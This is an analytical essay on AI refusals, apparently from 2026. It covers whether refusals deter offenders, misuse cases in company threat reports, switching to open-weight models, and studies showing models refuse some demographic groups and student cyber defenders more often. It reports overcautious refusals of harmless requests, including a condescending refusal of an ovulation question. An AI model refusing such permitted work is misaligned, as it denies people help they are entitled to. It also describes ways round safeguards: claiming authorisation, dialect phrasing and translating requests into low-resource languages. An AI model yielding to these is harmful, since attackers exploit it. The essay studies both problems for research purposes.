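### Impulsive, casual and organised offenders

These cases suggest that people who do harm fall roughly into three groups. Somebody acting on impulse may lose the urge, or do less damage, if an obstacle slows them down. A casual offender will take an easy opportunity but won't work for one. An organised offender has a plan and usually some money or helpers, and can look for another way to do the harm.

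The painkiller law fits this pattern, since it affected impulsive acts. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports pack limits for the same reason but suggests they are unlikely to do much for people who overdose repeatedly. Most people who saw the Pornhub warning seem to have been searching casually or by accident, and a very small group ignored it. Mexican methamphetamine suppliers were organised enough to replace the American labs.

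But the detailed results for methamphetamine labs don't support this distinction well. If better-equipped producers cope better with obstacles, the smallest labs should have declined most. The number of labs that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32%, but the number that could make between two and eight ounces fell by 54%. The number of the largest labs fell by 22%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Small producers also became more organised in response to the law by recruiting groups of buyers. People who used methamphetamine didn't have to be organised, because their dealers found new supplies.

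The 1995 crackdown shows that obstacles can hinder organised offenders too, since they had money and experience but for a time could not replace an ingredient. An obstacle's effect therefore depends on whether a good substitute exists and how quickly someone can supply it, as well as on how determined the offender is. For AI, the equivalent of a dealer would be a skilled person who gets past the safeguards, or uses a model that has none, and sells the result to people who would have given up at the first refusal.

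### What malicious users did after a refusal

AI companies publish threat reports about people whose accounts they banned for misuse. A few of the cases show what happened after a model refused.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has the clearest example of a refusal that failed to stop a harmful campaign. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. The plan included fake social media accounts and complaints from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

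The refusal did not stop the campaign, but it might have made it less effective. OpenAI's investigators found posts that matched the plan, but almost nobody had seen them. The YouTube videos had single-figure views, and the most popular meme they found on the art site Pixiv had 108. We can't attribute this failure to the refusal, because social media companies had also removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days, according to the user. OpenAI also found in its other cases that an account's popularity mattered more to a post's success than whether AI had written the post.

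Others kept using the service that had refused them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that was developing software to steal passwords. ChatGPT refused the group's openly malicious requests but helped with parts of the work until OpenAI banned its accounts. OpenAI found no evidence that this help went beyond what the group could have got from public sources.

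Some organised groups already have a substitute. The Chinese user's reports described operations with hundreds of staff that ran Chinese AI models on their own computers. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that used both Anthropic's Claude and local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, spent about three weeks attacking organisations with an AI access key stolen from an earlier victim. Blocking that account would have locked out the victim.

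Many harmful users are never refused because their requests look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes Cambodian scammers who mostly wanted translations, though they also asked for help with accounts and staff reports. A filter strict enough to stop them from translating a flirtatious message would also block many real couples. Such groups can also switch to other kinds of scams. The one in the report ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police.

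The organised groups in these reports behaved much as the methamphetamine trade did, but AI may be letting individuals act like organised groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing individuals who had each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. If a model can supply the skill and labour that a casual offender lacks, refusing that person prevents more harm than it used to, and assuming that someone working alone can't do much damage becomes more dangerous.

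### Why threat reports cannot measure deterrence

None of these cases shows a harmful user giving up for good, but that doesn't mean refusals never work. Investigators have little reason to write a case study about someone who asks once, is refused and drops the idea. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

Larger samples have the same problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. It included only those whose activity was known in enough detail to classify. That selection makes sense for studying attack techniques, but it leaves out anyone who never tried, gave up early or avoided detection.

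Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and the company eventually bans 80 of them. Perhaps refusals deterred 900 and the company caught 80 of the 100 who persisted. Or perhaps refusals deterred nobody and the company caught 80 of the 1,000. The company would publish the same number of cases either way.

The reports can also make refusals look more effective than they are. OpenAI only learned that the campaign against Takaichi had continued when the user returned to have a progress report edited. If the user had taken the progress report to another model, OpenAI would have seen a refused request and nothing more, just as if the user had abandoned the plan.

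Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk, partly by how much AI had helped with an attack. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rise could mean that attackers had become more dangerous or that Anthropic had got better at catching the dangerous ones. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of it.

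Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse described in Anthropic's September report involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well have put attackers off, but we can't tell from the lack of cases, because attackers may also have stuck with older models that were good enough, or misused the newer ones without anyone noticing.

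The accounts provide some evidence about types of harmful user. Guru and colleagues found that an actor's technical skill was only weakly correlated, at 0.28, with the rest of their risk score. The most dangerous users stood out by what they asked the model to do, especially once inside a victim's network. A developer therefore can't safely relax its filters for apparent amateurs or assume that experts are the main threat. That assumption would hurt security professionals, who are also experts.

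### Substitution to open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't screen their requests or ban them. Some people conclude that refusals by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are pointless, because harmful users will switch to an open-weight model and only honest customers will put up with the friction.

The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If they lagged by six months, for example, an attacker could download a model roughly as capable as the best closed models were six months earlier.

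A six-month-old model translates well enough for a scammer, so a refusal from a newer one achieves nothing if the scammer is willing to switch. An attacker who needs help that only the newest models can give has to wait until open-weight models catch up. Suppose a new model would enable ten serious attacks a month by people who could not otherwise carry them out. If it refuses to help with any of them and open-weight models catch up after six months, the refusals prevent up to 60 attacks. If they catch up after three months, the refusals prevent up to 30. The delay helps more if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited, although refusals can also slow the defenders down.

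Switching to an open-weight model also takes some effort. The strongest ones need expensive hardware, or a company willing to run them for the user, and somebody has to set them up. Operations with hundreds of staff can do this easily, but a person acting in a moment of anger may not bother. Refusals can therefore still deter impulsive and casual users after open-weight models have caught up.

We can include substitution in the earlier break-even calculation. Let $d$ be the share of harmful users who give up on the service that refuses them, $s$ the share of those who switch to another model, and $q$ the fraction of the intended harm that they can still do with it. The share of harm that friction prevents is then

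$$d\,(1 - sq).$$

If 30% give up, and half of those switch ($s$ = 0.5) to a substitute that lets them do 80% of the harm ($q$ = 0.8), friction prevents 18% of the harm instead of 30%, and the break-even figure rises from $858 to $1,430 per attempt. The claim that attackers face no friction assumes that $s$ and $q$ both equal 1, which may be nearly true of an organised scam group but not of someone who needs the newest model's abilities.

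Open-weight models weaken the case for wide blocking to prevent catastrophe, but they don't eliminate it. If answering one request could lead to a disaster, even a delay of a few months is valuable, especially if governments or companies can use that time to prepare. But once an open-weight model can give the same dangerous help, a wide safety margin on a closed model no longer stops a determined person, and it still burdens legitimate users as much as before. Developers should review each block as open-weight models improve, and be able to say which users it still deters.

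### How to measure deterrence directly

The best evidence would come from an experiment that assigned friction at random. A company could not responsibly answer half of its dangerous requests and refuse the rest, but a decoy service would avoid this problem. Scanlan and some of his colleagues had earlier built a decoy project, which appeared to users as three separate platforms, to study people looking for child abuse material.

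Researchers could advertise an invented AI service to people looking for help with, say, fraud. Each person who made a harmful request would randomly face no obstacle, a refusal, a question about their purpose or a demand for identification. Everyone who got through would find that the service had broken down, so it would never provide harmful help. The researchers would compare how many people in each group carried on to that point. Because the groups would be random, any difference too large to be chance would be the effect of the obstacle. The main weakness is that people who trust an unknown service with a criminal plan may be more careless than most criminals. An ethics board would also have to approve the deception.

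An AI company could run a more limited experiment on its real customers. It would refuse every dangerous request but randomly vary what came with the refusal, such as a reason or a warning that the account might be banned. It would then count how many users returned with the same aim over the next month. To distinguish a 10% abandonment rate from a 30% one by the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 60 harmful users in each group. If only 1% of flagged requests are harmful, as in the break-even example, that means about 6,000 flagged requests per group, which a large company could collect quickly.

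Neither experiment would show whether the people who gave up went elsewhere. To find out, several companies could agree to check, without sharing names, whether users refused by one company soon took the same project to another. Companies already share information about some of the accounts they ban. This check would miss people who switched to a model on their own computer, so researchers would also need to measure harm outside the AI services. If a company introduced a new filter in different countries at different times, researchers could compare the number of attacks coming from each country, much as Dobkin and colleagues compared states. Dobkin's team learned something from drug tests that they could not have learned by counting labs, and counting refused requests has the same limitation.

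Deciding who is harmful may be the hardest part. Suppose that 10% of harmful users and 20% of legitimate ones give up after a refusal. If half of the people the company labels as harmful are legitimate users, such as students or novelists, it will measure a 15% abandonment rate and overestimate how well refusals deter harmful users. Reviewers would need to judge each person's intent from the whole account history, without knowing which kind of refusal the person received.

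## Refusals to people described as less educated or foreign

Some legitimate users may face more refusal friction than others. The clearest evidence comes from a 2024 experiment in which one leading model refused three times as many questions when a short introduction described the user as foreign and less educated. Later studies suggest that such gaps have narrowed in many models, although most of those studies tested other traits or other kinds of question.

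### The biography experiment

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and recorded whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or chose no answer. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each model also answered the questions without a biography for comparison.

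The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'". Dr Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect, and Alexei describes in broken English how he fishes and repairs old cars in a Russian village.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
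|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

The table shows the share of questions each model refused. Describing a user as only less educated or only foreign made little difference to how often Claude refused. If the two small effects had added up, Claude would have refused less educated foreign users about 3.5% of the time, but it refused them almost 11% of the time. A test that varied one trait at a time would have missed this. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap.

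Some of the questions Claude refused were harmless. It would not tell a less educated foreign user on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. It replied that the question had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music, and suggested changing the subject. Claude answered the same question correctly for the other users and when it was given no biography. In other cases it declined because the vocabulary seemed too technical for someone from a small village. These refusals prevent no misuse, so they can't be justified as part of a safety margin.

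Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals by hand. They found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for more educated users and for the other two models.

### How far to trust the result

The biographies are caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. A language model wrote most of them, and few people mention their lack of schooling before asking a science question. Alexei's biography also combines poor English, little education, village life and Russian nationality, so any of these could have contributed to the refusals.

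Claude may also have misunderstood what the biography was for. When a question about amniotic eggs followed a biography of this kind, Claude replied that its own schooling had focused on practical things and that it was better at repairing cars. It seems to have been playing the character instead of answering him. Some of the mock dialect and refusals may therefore come from bad role-play rather than a judgement about what the user should know, though the user doesn't get an answer in either case.

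A second set of biographies partly addresses the problem by using pairs with the same hobbies and very similar language that differ only in level of education. Less education lowered Claude's share of correct SciQ answers from 94.1% to 91.7% for an American user, and from 94.8% to 69.3% for an Iranian user. The harm from combining less education with foreign origin therefore doesn't depend entirely on Alexei's broken English. Refusals and wrong answers both lower this score. GPT-4 showed no significant differences on these pairs.

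The experiment used only English questions and no real users. It covered just a few countries, which the researchers chose partly because they had already noticed odd treatment of people from those countries. Companies have since replaced all three models.

The set-up has a parallel in real use, because some chatbots remember what users tell them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores personal details and uses them in later conversations. A user who once mentioned leaving school early could have something like a biography attached to every later question.

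Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models withhold answers they could give correctly. Training on human ratings may teach models not to answer when they might mislead someone, and the training data may contain prejudice against people who speak English as a second language. Their experiment did not test either explanation.

### Newer models and other traits

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of the same kind on more recent models. They wrote 2,700 user profiles that varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and followed each with survey questions on contentious topics such as abortion and immigration.

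OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of these questions on the first attempt, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5.4%. Both had gaps of less than five percentage points between groups on every trait. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9%, and its widest gap was by ideology. It refused conservatives 25.5% of the time, liberals 16.2% and people with neutral views 11.9%. It also refused White users more often than users of any other race. Two of Meta's Llama models had gaps of two to six points by education, gender and age, and wider gaps by ideology and race.

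The education gap looks smaller than in 2024, but the two experiments are hard to compare. A company might reasonably decide that its chatbot should not give opinions on abortion, whereas withholding a fact from a science exam is plainly a mistake. The newer profiles also did not vary English proficiency or country of origin, so they can't show whether chatbots still refuse more often when users are both foreign and less educated.

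A gap of a few percentage points can also be large in relative terms. If GPT-6 Luna refused half of its users 1.2% of the time and the other half 3.6% of the time, its average refusal rate would be 2.4% and the gap would be well under five points. It would still refuse the second half three times as often as the first, the same ratio as in the original experiment.

Counting outright refusals can completely miss a gap between groups of users. Gemini often wrote an overview of the issue instead of the rating the question asked for. Even after repeated attempts, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got no usable rating for 47% of the questions from conservative users and 37% of those from liberal users, a difference that does not appear in Gemini's refusal rate.

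Several other studies ask a model to imitate a person instead of helping one. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open-weight models questions such as whether a Black person would find a text offensive. They tested 15 identities, three tasks and nine phrasings of the request. On the two more sensitive tasks, models refused 14.67% of requests to imitate a Black person, 12.34% for a White person and 4.24% for an able-bodied person. But the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the identity. The researchers conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of identity.

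Their results also show that refusal rates can change greatly between model generations. When asked to judge offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.10% of the time. Refusal rates for Alibaba's Qwen models also fell to nearly zero. The rate for Google's Gemma rose from under 0.2% in the first generation to 13.18% in the medium-sized Gemma 2. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports refusal rates of at most 4.01% on similar tasks among the small open models it covers.

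*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports a test in which researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer a survey about abortion as various women. The model refused for 61.2% of the women who had not finished high school, compared with 4.2% of those with some college education. Some of the refusals described the woman as a minor, so the model may have been reacting partly to age. The test also involved only role-play, so it doesn't show whether the model would refuse a real woman with the same education.

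### Dialect and languages other than English

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond when users state their identity and when only their dialect suggests it. They gave 2,219 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics to Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B and asked for a one-sentence response to each. Some requests stated that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man. Others had no biography but worded the instruction in African American, Singaporean or standard English.

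Qwen did not refuse any prompts. For Gemma, stating that the user was Black instead of White raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points, while stating that he was Singaporean lowered it by 1.8 points. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to respond properly were outright refusals. Most of the rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Haq and Saldías call the extra effort these evasions require of users an "interactional burden", which is a compliance cost in the administrative burden framework. The prompts were unfinished sentences, which are slightly confusing, but Gemma often completed the same sentence for one user and not for another.

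Gemma evaded 630 requests from users who said they were Black and only 116 with the instruction in African American English. Most of this difference seems to come from leaving out the biography, since standard English with no biography led to 95 evasions. Haq and Saldías call the difference a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safeguards, but only Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, did clearly better than standard English. The researchers also tested each dialect with a single instruction drafted with a language model's help, which is very different from how people write in a real conversation.

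Both models could also be vaguer with people who said they were Black or Singaporean. Asked to complete a sentence about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., they mentioned things like "legal trouble" to these users, but mentioned his corruption conviction when the request was written in dialect. Users who get the vaguer answer receive worse service, even though the model hasn't refused their request.

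Refusal rates don't capture every failure in languages other than English. *TukaBench* (2026) tested models in English and six African languages, and the models often refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. The languages differed more clearly in incoherent or off-topic replies, which were more common in African languages than in English. Someone who gets an irrelevant reply has to try again, just like someone who gets a refusal, and may find it harder to work out what went wrong.

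Speakers of less common languages don't always meet more refusals. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages for which they have less training data, while still answering harmless ones. This spares legitimate users some friction but protects the public less, and anyone who wants harmful help can translate a request into one of these languages.

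### Refusals about a group

Many studies measure refusals of requests that mention a group, regardless of who is asking. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four collections of prompts, including ToxiGen, which contains toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. A slightly older Llama model refused to respond to a message whose writer said they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Jewish users are more likely than others to write such a message, so members of the group probably bear more of this friction, but the test included no real users to confirm this.

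Comparing groups in this way can mislead if the prompts about one group are more toxic. Suppose that a model refuses 60% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 40% of those about another, the model will refuse 40% of the prompts about the first group and 30% about the second, despite treating them identically. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if all groups had the same mix of prompts:

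$$P_{\text{adj}}(R \mid g) = P(R \mid g, \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic}) + P(R \mid g, \text{harmless})\,P(\text{harmless}),$$

where $R$ is a refusal, $g$ is the group, and $P(\text{toxic})$ and $P(\text{harmless})$ are the shares in the whole collection. With equal shares, both groups in the example come out at 35%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction changed no group's rate by more than about 1.1 percentage points, and the largest change they report for any model is 2.16 points, so an uneven mix of prompts explains little of the difference between groups. It can't rule out that the harmless statements about one group were more awkward to respond to than those about another.

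Some models that interpret pictures are even less consistent. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) tested how six such models describe people of different ethnic groups. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49.1% about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% for any group. Some questions invited the models to guess someone's personality from a picture, which they have good reason to refuse, but the gaps also appeared when the question was only about appearance or setting. They persisted when Liao and colleagues replaced computer-generated pictures with real photographs. The two models with large gaps date from 2024.

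Unequal refusals can also occur in image editing. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT's refusal rate differed depending on whether the requested identity included "gay" or "straight". It also warns against treating a refusal as fixed, because the same request can get a different result on another try. Users who don't know this may take the first refusal as final instead of asking again.

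Researchers testing for bias often discard refusals before scoring the answers, so they can easily miss gaps like these. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American. When asked what action to take, it refused 58 times for the North Korean and 33 times for the American. The other two models never refused.

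Putting the refusals back into the usual scoring methods did not help. Most methods either flagged nearly everything or treated a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the treatment of North Koreans look better. Refusals were also difficult to count correctly. In the questions about what action to take, Kashif and colleagues found 20 refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which their search had not been set up to recognise. Missing those would have reduced the ratio between North Koreans and Americans from 1.76 to 1.15.

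### Refusals that protect the group

A high refusal rate can also benefit the group named in the request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B the same 800 requests for hateful material about each of 41 groups. The models were especially likely to refuse when the target was Mexican, Jewish, Muslim or transgender. They complied more often with requests to attack Americans, Canadians, French people, men and Taoists. In one case, a model declined to list stereotypes about Mexican people but listed them for French people.

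The person refused here wanted to insult somebody, so the refusal is not a mistake and nobody else needs to share the burden. The unfairness is to the people the model protects less, and the remedy is to refuse more of the attacks on them, whereas the remedy for refusing someone who is proud to be Jewish is to refuse less. Al Hasan and Biswas found high refusal rates for prompts about Jewish people, as did Khorramrouz and Levy, but combining their results would make no sense.

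Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. That conclusion depends heavily on one model, the Indian-developed Airavata, which gave harmful responses to 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave fewer harmful responses about disabled people than about any other group.

They also found that, across the 21 models, those that refused harmless prompts more often were no better at refusing harmful ones; the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones was almost exactly zero. On a collection of borderline prompts, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless ones and still answered 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% and answered 0.16%. Developers therefore have room to reduce unequal mistakes without giving up safety against everyday misuse of this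 kind. The comparison is weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse, where even a very low rate of harmful answers may be too high.

### Being refused more often and losing more each time

All of these studies measure how often models refuse. Two groups with the same refusal rate can still bear very different burdens, because a refusal may cost one person much more than another. For a group $g$, the average burden per request is

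$$B_g = r_g L_g,$$

where $r_g$ is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses and $L_g$ is the average loss from each refusal. The two inequalities multiply. If a group meets three times as many refusals and loses twice as much from each one, its burden is six times as large.

A test that counts refusals would record one for each of two people, even if the refusals affected them differently. For example, an AI might refuse to answer two people's questions about ovulation. One reads English easily, recognises the refusal as a mistake and finds the answer on a health website within a minute. The other reads little English, has no doctor nearby and takes the refusal to mean that the question was improper.

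There is much less evidence about how much a refusal harms these users than about how often they are refused. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that poor answers and refusals do the most damage to people who rely heavily on AI and have few ways of checking it, but they did not measure any effects on users. The closest evidence comes from the Social Security office closings, which reduced applications much more among high school dropouts than among college graduates. That suggests the same obstacle is harder for some people to overcome, but it doesn't show how much a less educated person loses when a chatbot refuses to answer.

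A company can measure unequal refusal rates by running the same questions with different user biographies, and it can reduce them by retraining the model. Unequal losses from refusals depend on users' circumstances outside the conversation, including whether they can reword a question, pay for another model or ask a knowledgeable friend. To measure those losses, researchers would have to follow real users after a refusal and find out whether they eventually got what they needed.

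A group can also face more refusals without losing much. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused political questions from conservatives roughly nine percentage points more often than those from liberals, a gap that is hard to justify. But someone who doesn't get a chatbot's opinion on abortion probably loses less than someone who can't find out when ovulation occurs.

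## Student cyber defenders whose explanations backfired

A natural response to a refusal is to explain who you are and why you are asking. In a study of students at an American cyber defence competition, AI models refused requests that included this kind of explanation almost twice as often as requests without one. All the requests were legitimate, but defenders have to ask about many of the same things as attackers.

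### A competition where everyone had permission

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students keep live computer systems running while professional hackers try to break in. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that the students wrote during the competition. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests. Each conversation had one prompt and one reply, and the replies came from three models released in 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

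The models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. They also refused 34.3% of prompts about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response, but none about log analysis.

The researchers listed 11 words common in descriptions of attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest.

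### Saying "I'm on the blue team"

Some students said they had permission, for example because they were on the blue team (the defenders) or the task was for a competition. Models refused 21.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something risky, so the researchers had a language model remove the statement from prompts while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

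In one example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition try-out. Llama refused. When the prompt was rewritten to request the same program for a "cybersecurity challenge" that would "enhance our skills", Llama outlined how to build it.

Writing an explanation is a compliance cost, and here it seems to have made a refusal more likely, though a newcomer would reasonably expect it to help. But one of the programmers on Cursor's forum got past a block by writing a paragraph about the project's purpose. Users have no instructions on how much to explain, so success depends on knowledge they pick up through practice or from colleagues. The learning cost is therefore highest for people who are new to these systems and have nobody to ask. Campbell and colleagues did not compare experienced and inexperienced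 students, so they can't say how much experience helps.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell's (2026) blog post about the study, adds that models seemed slightly more willing to help when students described an attack already under way. The benefit disappeared if the prompt also contained attack vocabulary or mentioned authorisation. The post gives no figures for this.

### Problems with the labels

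The researchers used a list of stock phrases to detect refusals. "I can't help" is a sensible choice, but the list also includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A model that examines a suspicious file and calls it potentially malicious has done what the student asked, yet the study counts its reply as a refusal. This could inflate the refusal figure for malware analysis in particular. The list would also miss a reply that was too vague to be useful but contained none of the phrases.

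Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the phrase list had flagged 50%. Since the two methods agreed on 80% of the replies, about a third of the flagged replies were not refusals, and about one in 20 of the unflagged ones were. If these error rates hold for all 2,390 replies, the mistakes roughly cancel out and the overall refusal rate is still about 12%. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable, because the mistakes may be concentrated in some of them.

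Keywords also determined each prompt's task. As printed, the pattern for firewall questions would match any prompt that mentions the company Oracle, because the name contains "acl", short for access control list. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts for each task, so the 43.8% refusal rate could be as few as 7 refusals out of 16 prompts. The paper's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation. The published percentages imply that this is 5 refusals out of 10 prompts.

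The rewriting test has a different weakness. Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting prompts that models had refused. If they rewrote only those, the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall, and some of the fall would come from chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, at a high-randomness setting, 12% to 24% of its test prompts switched between refusal and answer when researchers repeated them. Campbell and colleagues could have measured this effect by also resubmitting the refused prompts unchanged, but they report no such check.

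*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner design. The study gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening statement about the user's job, and with random variation in the answers switched off. Models told that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court refused 2 to 20 times as often, except Alibaba's Qwen 3, which almost never refused anything. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after these statements than after an explicit instruction to ignore their restrictions.

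The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, mentioning a supreme court raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma and Qwen hardly refused either way, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

### Keywords or meaning

Campbell and colleagues call attack vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but their prediction test seems to contradict this. They trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's meaning) scored 0.827.

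The two results are compatible. The percentages imply that only about 118 prompts contained any of the 11 words, and that these account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. A word can nearly triple the risk of refusal where it appears and still be a poor predictor, because nearly nine-tenths of the refused prompts contain none of the listed words. The list leaves out obvious candidates such as "malware" and "hack".

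The researchers conclude that models react to how close a request is in meaning to harmful material. That is plausible, but their test uses embeddings, which also reflect a prompt's topic and wording, so it can't separate those influences from meaning. The distinction matters because a refused user can easily replace an alarming word, but a defender who needs to know how malware survives a restart can't ask about something else.

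### Why a claim of permission counts for little

Attackers can also say they are on the blue team. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which someone posing as a Wikipedia security engineer asked Anthropic's Claude Code to look for weaknesses in the site's login system. Claude Code refused because it could not verify the claim. Jones and colleagues think this refusal was right, but point out that an AI system that refuses all such work would be useless to real security engineers.

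It would be dangerous for a model to believe everyone who claims to be authorised. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, Cisco's security researchers studied prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers and found that the attackers mostly just said they were allowed to do something, and the model complied. The competition results are consistent with this. Students who stated their authorisation were refused more often but still got an answer 78% of the time, and an attacker making the same claim could do equally well.

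A model may even be right to treat a claim of permission as a warning sign. Suppose that 1% of the people asking about a subject are attackers, and that 30% of attackers claim permission but only 5% of legitimate users do. The chance that someone who makes the claim is an attacker is then

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.01}{0.30 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 5.7\%.$$

Making the claim raises the estimated probability that a user is an attacker almost sixfold, although 94% of those who make it are honest. If experienced defenders learn to leave it out, so that only 2% of legitimate users still make it, the share of claimants who are attackers rises from 6% to 13%. The honest users who still make the claim, probably newcomers, then look even more suspicious.

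A developer can avoid this problem by asking for proof that is harder to fake, or by giving less weight to what users say about themselves. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by five properties, none of which depends on who the user claims to be. They include how much the request would contribute to an attack and how often legitimate users are likely to need the same help.

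### Defensive work on 2026 models

The competition models are now old, but newer ones still refuse a lot of defensive work. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 430 pieces of software with known weaknesses. For each piece, the researchers asked the model, in separate sessions, to explain a weakness, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the weakness is real) and write a working attack. Security experts rated how close each proof of concept came to a usable attack. The researchers counted explanations and the 157 less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

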